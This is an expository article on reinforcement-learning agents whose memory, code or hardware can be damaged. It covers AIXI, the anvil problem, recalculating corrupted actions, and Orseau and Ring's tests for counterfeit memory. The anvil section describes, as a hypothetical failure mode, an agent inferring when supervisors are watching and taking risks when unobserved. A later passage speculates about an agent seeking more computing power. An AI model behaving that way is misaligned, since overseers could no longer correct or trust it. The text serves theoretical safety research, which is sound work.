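# Reinforcement-learning agents whose memory or hardware can be damaged

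## The intact agent that reinforcement learning assumes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn to act well from rewards. The system, or agent, acts on an environment, which returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most of the theory assumes that the agent is outside the world it acts on, so its record of the past is correct, its program stays as its designers wrote it, and no event in the environment can damage either. But a real machine's memory chips, processor and motors are part of the same physical world it acts on, so events in that world can damage them.

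Suppose a warehouse robot has to reach a loading bay along one of two aisles. A barrier blocks one of them, but the robot cannot see which. On its first trip it turns left, meets the barrier and writes "left, barrier, no reward" to its log. Overnight, a memory fault changes "left" to "right". The log now places the barrier in the right aisle, and the standard theory has no term for the possibility that the log is wrong. Under that theory, the robot should turn left again in the morning, which takes it back to the barrier.

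### The interaction loop

In the standard account, the agent and its environment interact in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent selects an action $a_k$, the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, and cycle $k+1$ begins. The history is the sequence of actions and observations, including rewards, that actually passed between the two. A memory state is whatever the agent has stored at a given moment. A policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every memory state. In the standard theory the memory state always equals the history, so most authors define policies on histories and don't need a separate term for the memory state. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, call the history the agent's memory when they introduce the undamaged case.

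Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Two shared tapes connect them. The agent writes its action on one, and the environment reads it and writes its reply on the other. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and the two work tapes are "mutually inaccessible". The environment can therefore send the agent any message, but it cannot access the agent's work tape.

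The agent maximises the sum of future rewards, since the next reward alone is a poor guide. In Hutter's example, a series of chess games where only a win is rewarded, an agent that looked one move ahead would play very badly. But a sum over an endless future can grow without limit, so two policies may both have infinite sums. One remedy is to give the agent a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles. Another is discounting, which multiplies the reward of cycle $t$ by a weight $\gamma_t$ and chooses the weights so that their total is finite. With weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, a reward of 1 in every cycle adds up to 10.

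A deterministic policy gives one action for each memory state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, so two runs of the same agent in the same environment can differ. An agent that knows its history gains nothing from choosing at random in this setting. If turning left is worth 1.8 and turning right 1.2, choosing randomly between them is worth less on average than always turning left.

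None of this requires the agent to see the whole world. Theorists call a problem partially observable when the observations leave some of the environment's state hidden, as they do for a robot that cannot see down the aisles. Hutter handles such cases by treating the complete history as the state, so he doesn't need to assume that the latest observation sums up the situation (the Markov property) or that the environment's rules stay constant. The drawback is that every state occurs at most once in the agent's life. But only parts of the environment are hidden. A robot that has tried only one aisle has little evidence, but that evidence is sound, so it can work out how probable each arrangement of the warehouse is. The overnight fault instead leaves the robot with false evidence and no sign that anything is missing.

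### AIXI, step by step

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, is the purest form of the intact agent. It weights every computable environment by its simplicity and maximises expected reward. AIXI is easiest to explain by starting with a simpler case in which the agent already has the right probabilities.

Let $\mu(o,r \mid h,a)$ be the true probability of observation $o$ and reward $r$ after history $h$ and action $a$. The best achievable value from $h$ onward is then

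$$V(h) = \max_a \sum_{o,r} \mu(o,r \mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r + V(h\,a\,o\,r)\,\bigr],$$

with $V = 0$ once the lifetime is over. The sum averages over what the environment might do, and the maximum picks the agent's best reply.

Suppose the barrier is in the right aisle with probability 0.8 and in the left with probability 0.2, and the robot makes two trips, with a reward of 1 each time it reaches the bay. Turning left first earns 0.8 on average and reveals where the barrier is, so the second trip earns 1 for certain and the expected total is 1.8. Turning right first gives 0.2 plus 1, or 1.2. The best plan fixed in advance is to turn left both times, which gives only 1.6. Alternating between averaging and maximising adds the other 0.2 because the robot makes its second choice after seeing the result of the first.

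If the warehouse were unknown, AIXI would get probabilities such as the 0.8 from a prior over every environment that a program could compute. The prior assigns each environment a probability before any evidence. A deterministic environment is a program $q$ that reads actions and writes observations and rewards. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, since they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

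The prior favours simple environments, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Given a universal machine $U$, which can run any program, the complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ output $x$. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program prints it, while a typical random string of the same length has no program much shorter than itself. Changing the universal machine shifts $K(x)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. No program can compute $K$ exactly, but one can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs that output $x$.

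AIXI gives a program of length $\ell(q)$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, which is the chance that $\ell(q)$ tosses of a fair coin would spell out that program. If a 10-bit program describes the warehouse with the barrier on the right and a 12-bit program the one with the barrier on the left, their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096. That is a ratio of four to one, and if no other program were in play it would give the 0.8 and 0.2 used above. (Real programs for a warehouse would be far longer. Only the difference in length matters to the ratio.)

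For prediction without actions, this scheme goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 defined the probability of a string as the total weight of all programs whose output begins with it:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q)=x*} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

These numbers do not quite behave like ordinary probabilities. Some programs write $x$ and then never write another symbol. Their weight counts towards $x$ but towards no continuation of $x$. If $x$ has weight 0.5, its continuations $x0$ and $x1$ might have 0.3 and 0.15, with 0.05 missing. An assignment $\nu$ of this sort is a semimeasure, which means that

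$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_{b} \nu(xb),$$

where $b$ runs over the possible next symbols, and the empty string has weight at most one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain the gap by the fact that interaction may end after finitely many steps. Normalisation can close it: dividing each continuation by the sum of all of them makes the probabilities add up to one. It also removes from the calculation whatever chance there was that the sequence would simply stop.

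Solomonoff proved that predictions from $\xi$ converge to those of $\mu$ whenever a computable distribution $\mu$ generates the data. For a binary sequence, the expected squared errors sum to at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ over the infinite future, up to an additive constant. This bound is roughly 35 for a distribution that takes 100 bits to describe. Because the sum is finite, the errors must approach zero.

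AIXI puts this prior in place of the unknown $\mu$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl[r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The line is easier to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the listed observations and rewards. The observations and rewards up to cycle $k-1$ are the agent's record, and the rest are an imagined future. The bracket contains the reward from that future. The alternating sums and maxima work as they did for the robot with two trips, but over $m-k+1$ cycles, and "arg max" returns the action that achieves the highest value. The agent needs no extra rule for learning, because a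 program is permanently excluded from the sum once its output disagrees with the record.

AIXI's predictions converge along the actions it takes, but this does not guarantee that it acts well, since it may never try the action that would have taught it most. Hutter proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. He expects the stronger claim, that AIXI is universally optimal, to hold but has not proved it.

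### Other goals for the same agent

A universal agent is any agent built like AIXI, possibly with a utility function other than reward. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* defines four of them. A utility function $u(h)$ assigns a number to each history $h$, and a horizon function $w(t,j)$ sets how much weight an agent choosing at time $t$ gives to utility at time $j$. The total prior weight of the environments consistent with $h$ is $\rho(h)$.

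- The reward-seeking agent has $u(h)$ equal to the latest reward. It gives weight 1 to every step up to a fixed distance $m$ ahead and 0 beyond. AIXI is the case in which $\rho$ is the simplicity-weighted prior.
- The goal-seeking agent has $u(h)=1$ at the moment when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and 0 at all other times. It can reach the goal at most once, and the weight $w(t,j)=2^{t-j}$ halves with each step of delay.
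- The prediction-seeking agent has $u(h)=1$ whenever it predicted its latest observation correctly and 0 otherwise, with the same horizon as the reward-seeking agent.
- The knowledge-seeking agent has $u(h)=-\rho(h)$ and looks only at the step exactly $m$ cycles ahead. It gains by making $\rho(h)$ small, which means ruling out as much of the prior as it can.

In the warehouse, these goals lead to different preferences. The reward-seeking agent turns left, and so does an agent whose goal is to reach the bay. With halving weights, going left first is worth 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 to the second agent, and going right first is worth 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The other two agents have no preference between the aisles, because either turn reveals where the barrier is, and the best guess about the next observation is right with probability 0.8 either way.

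*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed the knowledge-seeking agent, which needs no teacher to give it rewards. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) compared all four types of agent in a setting where the environment can read the agent's code but cannot write to it. Because the four agents share all their machinery, any difference in how they respond to damage must come from what they seek.

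### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's division of mind from matter. Nothing that happens in the environment overwrites its policy. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons and has no reason to think that the game is running his mind. The same comparison organises Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of what changes when the player is part of the game. A dualistic agent, in the sense used there, is separate from its environment and joined to it only by actions and observations. An embedded agent is one whose memory, code or computation is part of the environment. The survey lists four marks of embeddedness: the agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself,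 and consists of the same sort of parts as everything around it. (Hutter's 2003 article also describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but he means only that the two interact.)

AIXI's prior covers only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is therefore missing from the first one's hypotheses. A variant called reflective AIXI fixes this by giving the agent and its environments access to the same oracle, a device that solves problems no ordinary program can. Wyeth and Hutter rate it highly but add that it still assumes unlimited computation.

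AIXI's model also cannot represent its own hardware. According to the anvil argument, such an agent therefore could not conceive of a falling anvil destroying it. At the opposite extreme, Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, consider agents that the environment itself computes.

### Four assumptions in one equation

The one-line equation describes an intact agent, whose stored history is true and complete. The agent runs the policy its designers gave it and performs the action it selects. Its computation finishes in every cycle and never stops permanently. Each of these assumptions enters the equation at a different point.

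The condition under the last sum uses the stored history by requiring a program to reproduce every recorded observation when given every recorded action. With its true log, the robot keeps only the 12-bit program and turns right, but with the altered log it keeps only the 10-bit program, which predicts a certain reward on the left. When the robot meets the barrier a second time, the log shows a barrier in each aisle. This rules out both programs and leaves longer ones, perhaps with two barriers or with one that moves. All of these programs are given "right" as the first action, so none can represent the fact that the robot never went right.

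In his 2012 survey, Hutter attributes "perfect memory" to AIXI in passing, as one of many traits of intelligence. This assumption is very convenient because the agent can use its complete and accurate history as the state and never has to recheck evidence. Solomonoff's convergence proof also applies, because the sequence the agent reads is the one the environment produced.

The assumption about the policy is in the later maxima, from $\max_{a_{k+1}}$ to $\max_{a_m}$. Because of them, the present action's value is calculated as if the same rule will choose all the later actions. Turning left was worth 1.8 because the robot would make a second trip and use what it had learned. If a fault were going to install a program that always turns left, the two first moves would be worth 1.6 and 1.0. The recursive equation works because, with a stable rule, value now is reward now plus the value of continuing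 well.

A stable rule also makes part of the log redundant. Hutter notes in a footnote that a policy does not need its past actions as input, because applying the rule to the observations recovers them. The warehouse robot could repair its log this way, by computing that its rule would have chosen left on the first morning. AIXI's equation does not check logged actions against the rule, but Orseau and Ring use the same idea to test for counterfeit memory, which is a stored history that differs from the true one.

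The symbol $a_k$ stands for the output of the rule, the signal that the environment receives, and the entry in the record. Because these three always agree, the theory can treat actions as given conditions and never has to predict them. Hutter notes that the actions are "pure spectators" in the convergence proof. A slipping wheel is compatible with this scheme, since the theorist can count the wheel as part of the environment and let the agent learn that "left" sometimes produces a skid.

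A fault between the rule and the outgoing signal is more awkward. It causes action corruption, in which the agent performs an action its rule did not select, and the later maxima assign this no probability. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Such an agent might judge the right path by what happens when it is broken, and so keep going left even if the right path is good.

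The last assumption covers both time and survival. The agent must finish computing the arg max before the environment moves, and in the picture with two Turing machines the environment waits as long as that takes. No real computation could finish it, because AIXI is only limit-computable. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but it can never determine that the guesses have settled. Hutter's time-bounded version competes with all programs of length $l$ and running time $t$ whose performance it can verify, and it needs about $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle after a start-up phase that takes even more. He counts the separation of learning speed from computing time among the key insights that made an elegant theory possible. The theory also led to a practical approximation of AIXI, which learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without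 being told the rules.

The bracket adds up rewards through the last cycle, $m$, whatever happens before it, so the formula assumes that the agent survives. Hutter saw the difficulty for robots. One with a draining battery may work perfectly and then suddenly stop before it has had time to learn to recharge, and he concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities to stay alive. But he describes its death as zero reward from then on, which keeps the dead robot in the loop. A semimeasure's probabilities can sum to less than one, and the shortfall can instead be read as the probability that the interaction ends and no further observation arrives.

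| Assumption | Damage that breaks it | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| The stored history is true and complete | Altered, lost or invented records | "Left" becomes "right" in the log |
| The policy that runs is the one designed | Changes to the code, by the agent or by the environment | A new program always turns left |
| The selected action is the one performed | A fault between the rule and the outgoing signal | The rule selects right and the motor controller receives "left" |
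| The computation always finishes and never ends for good | Too little time or memory; shutdown or destruction | The battery runs flat halfway down the aisle |

In a physical machine, these failures are hard to separate because the program and the log often share the same memory chips, and one burst of faults can reach both. Theorists have mostly treated them separately anyway. Orseau and Ring, for instance, let the environment rewrite the agent's memory but assume that its code stays safe. They acknowledge that an agent whose code may also have changed can no longer check an old action by working out what it would have done.

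## Whether AIXI can learn that its own hardware is breakable

AIXI's equation has no term for damage to the machine that computes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, concluded that AIXI would end up destroying that machine. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* quotes his prediction that both AIXI and AIXItl, Hutter's time-bounded version, would sooner or later drop an anvil on themselves "just to see what happens". Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, works this out as a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. (He warns readers that Xia's opinions are not necessarily Hutter's.)

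### The anvil argument

The argument has five steps.

1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes actions as input and returns observations and rewards.
2. The program does not produce the actions. AIXI's own rule does that, from the record it holds at the time, and the equation applies the same rule in every future cycle.
3. No hypothesis therefore describes AIXI's future choices as depending on a physical object that stores its memories and could break.
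4. So AIXI cannot represent the fact that crushing this object would change how it chooses.
5. An agent that sees no loss in the crushing will sooner or later try it.

Everything up to the fourth step comes almost directly from the definition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes the point in Bayesian terms, saying that AIXI has prior beliefs only about the environment and treats its choice of policy as independent of that environment. More information about the hardware would not obviously help. Xia proposes a scanner that sweeps over AIXI's transistors and writes a 0 or a 1 to AIXI's input for each one. AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output very well, but Bensinger replies that it would still calculate every future action by applying its rule to an undamaged record. It would have accurate beliefs about the hardware but no way to connect that hardware with its own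 choices.

AIXI has no curiosity apart from its interest in reward, so it will try the anvil only if it expects more reward from doing so. Suppose the warehouse robot has 100 trips left and earns a reward of 1 on each. One hypothesis, with probability 0.01, predicts that it will earn 3 per trip once an anvil has landed on its controller. All the others predict no change. Dropping the anvil is then worth 0.01 × 300 + 0.99 × 100 = 102, against 100 for leaving it alone, so the robot drops it. If half of the total probability shifts from the hypotheses that predict no change to ones that predict zero reward after the impact, the value of dropping the anvil falls to 0.01 × 300 + 0.49 × 100 = 52, and the robot leaves it alone. The robot still cannot represent that it would stop choosing actions, but its behaviour depends on the reward that its hypotheses predict after the impact.

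AIXI's definition supports the claim that nothing in its construction guarantees it will protect itself. The stronger claim, that AIXI will destroy itself, also requires an account of what it would have learned by the time it encounters an anvil that could crush its hardware. Wyeth and Hutter found a similar gap for joint AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions along with its observations. Other researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this variant fails. Wyeth and Hutter's proof that it fails to learn a very simple environment requires an adversary to pick the actions.

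### Teaching avoidance through reward

Hutter has suggested that a person could watch AIXI and press a button to reward good decisions. Xia applies this to anvils by having the supervisor lower the reward a little as the robot lifts the anvil, or as it moves towards the rim of a volcano. AIXI doesn't need to understand death to avoid actions that lower its reward. Xia accepts the account of AIXI's hypotheses and disputes only the claim that AIXI will try the anvil. The method works in the example above, since a penalty of 3 outweighs an expected gain of 2.

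But some dangers give no warning. A trainer can teach a robot to avoid cliffs altogether, but a mountain-rescue robot has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement can destroy it. A small penalty also fails if AIXI gives enough weight to a large reward at the foot of the cliff. Bensinger estimates that the expected penalty might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still collect, which is 400 for the warehouse robot. Avoiding a penalty that large might then determine everything AIXI does.

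His more serious objection is that AIXI learns about its supervisors from the penalties. It can notice that a hand moves towards the button before each penalty, infer that an unsupervised cliff carries no penalty, and go to the edge when nobody is watching. It would receive no penalty there, which would confirm the inference. AIXI would also have no reason to avoid a danger that it expects the supervisors to overlook. Xia protests that Solomonoff's method is extremely good at generalising, so eight painful examples should be enough to predict a ninth. That is true, but AIXI would be generalising from a record of what people punish. The objection is much weaker where the damage itself lowers the reward. For example, a robot that makes fewer deliveries with every bent wheel gets evidence about the effects of the damage itself.

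### A model of its own body

Readers of the dialogue proposed several ways AIXI could collect evidence of that kind. One commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* had discussed the matter with Hutter and reports that Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. On this account, an agent will model itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as a person sees their own hand holding a pen. The model would cover the agent's hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores the actions.

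Another commenter imagines AIXI running on machines in several cities that share their data. Whenever someone destroys one, AIXI can no longer see or act in that city. It could learn from these losses without losing everything. In a further scenario, AIXI discovers a computer, BRAIN, whose outputs match its own actions. It suspects that BRAIN is what moves things in the world and tests this with a trivial change, because a large one would be very harmful if the suspicion were right.

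In these cases AIXI could behave sensibly despite a false picture of itself, by protecting the computer as its only means of earning reward. Bensinger finds the BRAIN scenario reasonable, but cautions that AIXI would treat BRAIN like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and people take more risks with a useful tool than with something they believe to be themselves. AIXI might also expect to keep acting by some other means. If it has noticed that grit on the lens spoils its view, it may predict that smashing the camera will let it see more clearly.

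Whether AIXI would expect its rewards to stop depends on the lengths of programs. Bensinger argues that a program that reproduces the whole record so far and then outputs zeros forever needs extra code to specify the change. A shorter program predicts that experience will continue as before, and every run of bad rewards AIXI has experienced has ended. He argues that adding programs that can halt makes no difference, since specifying the halt also takes extra bits. Later formulations of AIXI do allow for death, which they represent as missing probability.

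A commenter replied that the program predicting continued pictures and rewards is the longer one. A program that simulates the physics of the room, including the computer and its camera, already predicts that the camera stops working after the impact. It would need an exception for one lump of matter to keep the pictures and rewards coming. Another commenter objected that every program AIXI gives much weight must single out that lump anyway, because that is where it finds AIXI's observations. Neither side measured the programs' lengths. But both kinds of program have to specify where the camera signal is, and a severed cable carries no picture. The first commenter's reply therefore looks stronger for an agent with long experience of physical objects, and Bensinger's argument looks stronger for one that has seen little.

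### Other learners and other dualists

The anvil is also a somewhat unfair test, since any learner can face a danger it has no evidence of. Xia says that really new experiences are hard for every reasoner, and one commenter adds that his children would have been maimed or killed by this sort of mistake without their parents' supervision.

Bensinger answers by separating errors caused by too little data from errors caused by a bad prior. Someone who has never taken a hallucinogen can study its effects on mice and other people, then infer that their own brain is similar. AIXI can study other machines equally well, but it cannot infer that it is similar to them. If it watched an anvil crush a physically identical twin, it would receive one more observation, but none of its hypotheses would connect the twin's computation to its own choices. This difference from human learners is real, but how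 much it matters again depends on whether AIXI's model of its own body already predicts the loss of reward.

People who believe in immortal souls are also dualists, but a commenter points out that they still wear helmets where heavy things might fall and go to hospital when they are ill. This weakens the strong claim, because it shows that people can have a mistaken theory of their own minds and still take ordinary precautions. It is less reassuring about AIXI. People have parents and an evolved sense of pain, and Bensinger notes that their hypotheses include death even when they believe in an afterlife. Engineers would have to give AIXI substitutes for these.

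### Actions that the rule did not select

These replies mostly try to produce safe behaviour despite the gap in AIXI's hypotheses, but one of Xia's proposals comes closer to filling it. In a controlled laboratory, engineers could make small, "just-barely-safe" changes to the hardware, for example by holding a magnet to a fuse to slow the right arm. AIXI could then learn which hardware changes go with which changes in its behaviour. Whether it learns the right lesson depends on how it treats past actions it did not choose.

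A history is on-policy if each action in it is the one the agent's policy selects given what came before that action. It is off-policy if at least one action differs from the one the policy selects. Action corruption produces off-policy histories.

AIXI's usual definition says surprisingly little about them. In its short form the definition picks the best policy from the start:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi},$$

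where $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$ is the expected total reward from following policy $\pi$ under AIXI's prior $\xi$. Suppose the best policy always turns left on the first trip. Histories that begin with a right turn then have probability zero under that policy, so its behaviour after a right turn has no effect on the maximum, and the definition leaves it open. Wyeth and Hutter note in a footnote that the optimal policy may ignore its constraint on actions off-policy. Cole Wyeth had disagreed with Hutter about anvils for some time before they traced the disagreement to this gap, which each of them had been filling in a different way.

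The obvious way to extend AIXI to histories that contain corrupted actions, called the naive extension, is to take the stored history as it stands and choose the best continuation. Hypotheses take the performed actions as inputs, so they don't have to explain why those actions occurred. The agent can therefore learn what a corrupted action leads to, but the action gives it no evidence that its hardware is failing to carry out its choices.

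Wyeth's alternative discards the stored actions and recalculates them. Let $e_i$ be the observation and reward of cycle $i$, and fix a rule for breaking ties so that $\pi^{*}$ always gives a single action. Then

$$a^{*}_t = \pi^{*}(a^{*}_1 e_1 \ldots a^{*}_{t-1} e_{t-1}).$$

The agent works out which action its policy would have chosen in the first cycle, uses that action and the first stored observation to work out the second, and continues to the present. It then chooses its next action using this recalculated history, called a policy-consistent memory because every action in it is the one the policy would have chosen. If the originally recorded actions already match the policy, the agent behaves exactly as it would without the recalculation. Recalculating multiplies the running time by roughly the number of cycles so far, but it doesn't make AIXI harder to approximate in principle.

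### A probe on the warehouse robot

Suppose the robot already knows that the left aisle is clear and the right one is blocked. Engineers attach a probe to its controller, with a lamp that the robot can see. While the lamp is on, the probe swaps the commands "left" and "right" before they reach the motors. The log records the command the motors receive, and the camera shows which aisle the robot enters.

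Consider three hypotheses about the lamp:

- It has no effect.
- It reverses the turn.
- It makes the turn random, with equal chances.

Suppose the programs for reversal and randomness are each four bits longer than the program for no effect. No effect then has a weight of 16, and the other two have a weight of 1 each. Before the first trip with the lamp on, both versions calculate that selecting left leads to the left aisle with probability 16.5/18, or 0.917. Both select left, and the probe sends them right, into the barrier.

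The naive version now has "right" in its log and the right aisle in its camera record, which is what the "no effect" hypothesis predicts. Given "right" as input, the reversal hypothesis predicts the left aisle, so the agent rules it out even though it is true. The recalculating version works out that its rule selected left. Since the camera shows the right aisle, it rules out "no effect" and favours reversal over randomness by two to one. On the next trip it selects right, the probe turns this into left, and the robot reaches the bay.

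| Trip with the lamp on | Naive version: selected, performed | Its probability afterwards that selecting left leads left | Recalculating version: selected, performed | Its probability afterwards that selecting left leads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, right | 0.985 | left, right | 0.167 |
| 2 | left, right | 0.992 | right, left | 0.100 |
| 3 | left, right | 0.996 | right, left | 0.056 |

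The true probability is zero throughout. The naive version fails on every trip and assigns an increasing probability to the lamp being harmless. A longer experiment would not help, because the agent takes each corrupted action in its record as given and does not try to explain it.

The result depends on the point at which the log records the turn. If the log stored the turn that the rule selected, the naive version would learn about the probe the same way it learns about a slipping wheel. It has trouble only with faults that occur between the rule and the record. Recalculation fixes this by restoring the selected action as the input.

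Wyeth proved a general result behind the example. Let $f$ describe the corruption: it gives the probability that the agent performs each possible action when its rule has selected action $a$, and it may depend on earlier events. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_f$ be an environment that first applies $f$ to the action it receives and then responds as $\mu$ would. For every sequence of observations and rewards $e_{1:t}$,

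$$P(e_{1:t} \mid \text{corrupted recalculating AIXI in } \mu) = P(e_{1:t} \mid \text{intact AIXI in } \mu_f).$$

The proof moves the corruption from inside the agent, on the left, to inside the environment, on the right. In both cases, the rule selects an action from past observations, $f$ changes it, and $\mu$ responds. Because rewards are part of the sequence, the two agents also have the same expected reward. If $f$ is computable, AIXI's prior already covers $\mu_f$ as an ordinary environment. Wyeth concludes that the recalculating version deals optimally with computable corruption. This optimality is relative to AIXI's prior, so an agent with no evidence about anvils can still make a fatal mistake.

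### From small interference to an anvil

That evidence can come from harmless experiments. Engineers might flip one signal with a probe, slow an arm with a magnet, and briefly cut the power to a circuit. A program could list each effect as a separate exception, but as the list grows, a shorter program will describe the controller as an electrical device and derive all the effects from its physics. That program also predicts that if an anvil fell on the controller, the selected action would never reach the motors again and the reward might be zero from then on. The agent compares this outcome with its other options and avoids the anvil.

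AIXI still has no hypothesis in which the way it chooses actions depends on the controller. But it does have a hypothesis about what happens to its choices afterwards, which is enough to make dropping the anvil a bad option. The first four steps of the anvil argument still hold, but the fifth does not follow for an agent with this training. The naive version cannot learn what happens to its choices, because it has no record of the mismatch between the actions it selects and the actions performed.

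Wyeth expects the agent to keep treating its selections as having an effect, even though the controller's physics determines what the robot does whether or not anyone interferes. Every hypothesis receives the recalculated action with certainty, while predicting the same action from the circuits would be very hard. The agent should therefore favor hypotheses that use this input whenever the hardware works properly. When the probe is on, a hypothesis that includes the probe is better.

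Several gaps remain between this result and a working robot. A real machine could only approximate AIXI, and its approximation would improve with more computing power. The machine might then judge its older, cruder choices to be corrupted and seek more computing power to prevent further corruption. Wyeth suspects that this could happen under some approximation schemes but has not proved it. The agent also learns about its hardware only from interference whose effects it can observe, and it may learn nothing about itself from the mere existence of other computers. In a wiki entry, Fox claims only that carefully redefining off-policy behaviour may patch the anvil problem in practice.

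Recalculation also needs an intact rule and true observations. It can undo the fault that changed "left" to "right" in the warehouse log. If the fault had instead changed "barrier, no reward" to "bay, reward", the robot would use the false observation in every later step and recalculate a past in which it kept turning left. Bensinger had already raised a related difficulty, that any training by experience achieves little if the tampering makes the agent forget it.

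## How an agent could tell that its memory is false

An agent can sometimes detect a false observation by recalculating its past actions and comparing them with the recorded ones, though recalculation cannot correct the observation. Suppose the warehouse robot turned left on its first trip and met the barrier, then turned right on its second and reached the loading bay. A fault later changes the first observation from "barrier, no reward" to "bay, reward". A robot that had reached the bay by turning left would have turned left again, but the log shows a right turn, so at least one entry must be wrong. If the fault had happened before the second trip, the robot could not have noticed it, because the log would have contained no later action to compare.

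Orseau and Ring turned this comparison into a general test and asked how far an agent could rely on it. They gave the agent unlimited computing power, so limited computing power could not have caused any failure they found.

### When the environment writes the memory

Orseau and Ring let the environment's output be the agent's entire next memory, instead of a single observation that the agent adds to its record. If $m_t$ is the memory state at time $t$ and $o_t$ is the environment's output, then

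$$m_1 = \lambda, \qquad m_{t+1} = o_t,$$

where $\lambda$ is the empty string. An environment that leaves the past alone copies the old memory and adds the latest action and observation at the end. Other environments delete entries, alter them, or write an invented past of any length. The agent does not suspect any of this. It calculates the value of each action as if $m_t$ were its history, much as people rely on their memories without asking whether someone has changed them. The model covers accidents, such as amnesia after a car crash, as well as deliberate attacks. Throughout this part of the work the agent's code stays intact and the environment is deterministic.

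Orseau and Ring call a memory true if it meets two conditions:

- At every time $t$ it contains $t-1$ pairs of an action and an observation, one for each completed cycle.
- Every earlier memory is a prefix of every later one, so the record grows only by adding pairs at the end.

A memory is defined as either true or counterfeit according to how it developed, so the same text can be true in one run and counterfeit in another.

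The definition doesn't require the added action to be the one the agent has just performed. If the robot turns left and the environment adds "right", the record has the correct length and its old entries are unchanged, so it would count as true. Orseau and Ring's first theorem fails without this requirement, so the definition is best read as including it. No similar requirement is possible for observations, because an observation is whatever the environment first writes. If a faulty camera shows a barrier in an empty aisle, the resulting memory is therefore true by the definition, though misleading.

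### An action the agent would never have taken

Let $\pi$ be the agent's deterministic policy, and let a dot mark an entry that the environment may have altered. A memory of $k$ pairs is policy-consistent if

$$\dot a_i = \pi(\dot o_1 \ldots \dot o_{i-1}) \quad \text{for every } i \le k,$$

a condition that recalculated memories always meet. Theorem 1 states that an agent can prove some memories to be counterfeit. Suppose a memory is true. Then at each earlier time the agent's memory was an opening part of the present one. The agent applied $\pi$ to that part and performed the result, and the environment added that action to the record. Every recorded action must therefore match the policy. If even one does not, the memory is counterfeit.

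The agent needs only its own rule for this test, again with a fixed way of breaking ties. Its memory is always empty at the start, so its first action is always the same. If the warehouse robot's rule starts with a left turn, any record that starts with a right turn is false.

The test is good at detecting random damage to actions. If a fault overwrites 20 recorded turns with random choices between left and right, the chance that all 20 match the policy is $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. The test is worse at detecting damage to observations, because it detects a changed observation only if the change would have led to a different action later. If the floor's temperature never affects which way the robot turns, the test can't detect a false temperature reading.

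A failed test also does not identify the false entry. In the log of two trips, the fault could be in the first observation or in the second action. Since AIXI's equation does not include the test, designers would have to add it and decide what the agent should do when it fails. (Researchers have since studied a related ability in language models, by checking whether they recognise outputs that someone else has inserted.)

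### Deleting half of the past

Theorem 2 shows that a long record of complicated behaviour can be faked, although Theorem 1 might suggest otherwise. A modification is a step at which the old memory is not a prefix of the new one. An agent may have a policy-consistent memory that grows in proportion to the time passed, even though the number of modifications has also grown in proportion to that time.

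The proof constructs an environment that repeats a simple procedure. With rounds of ten steps, it works like this:

1. For ten steps, the environment adds actions and observations to the record normally.
2. It deletes the last five pairs and changes the last observation that remains.
3. It starts the next round from this shortened record.

| Round | Steps passed | Pairs in the record after the cut | Modifications so far |
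|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| 20 | 200 | 100 | 20 |

(The table counts each cut as part of the tenth step. If the cut takes a step of its own, the totals are slightly higher.)

After 200 steps the agent remembers only 100, and every recorded action still fits its policy. The altered observation is always the last entry in the record, so no recorded action depends on it yet. The agent then applies its policy to the altered record, so its next action fits too. The environment can create this false memory without using any information about the policy, because the agent itself produces every action in it.

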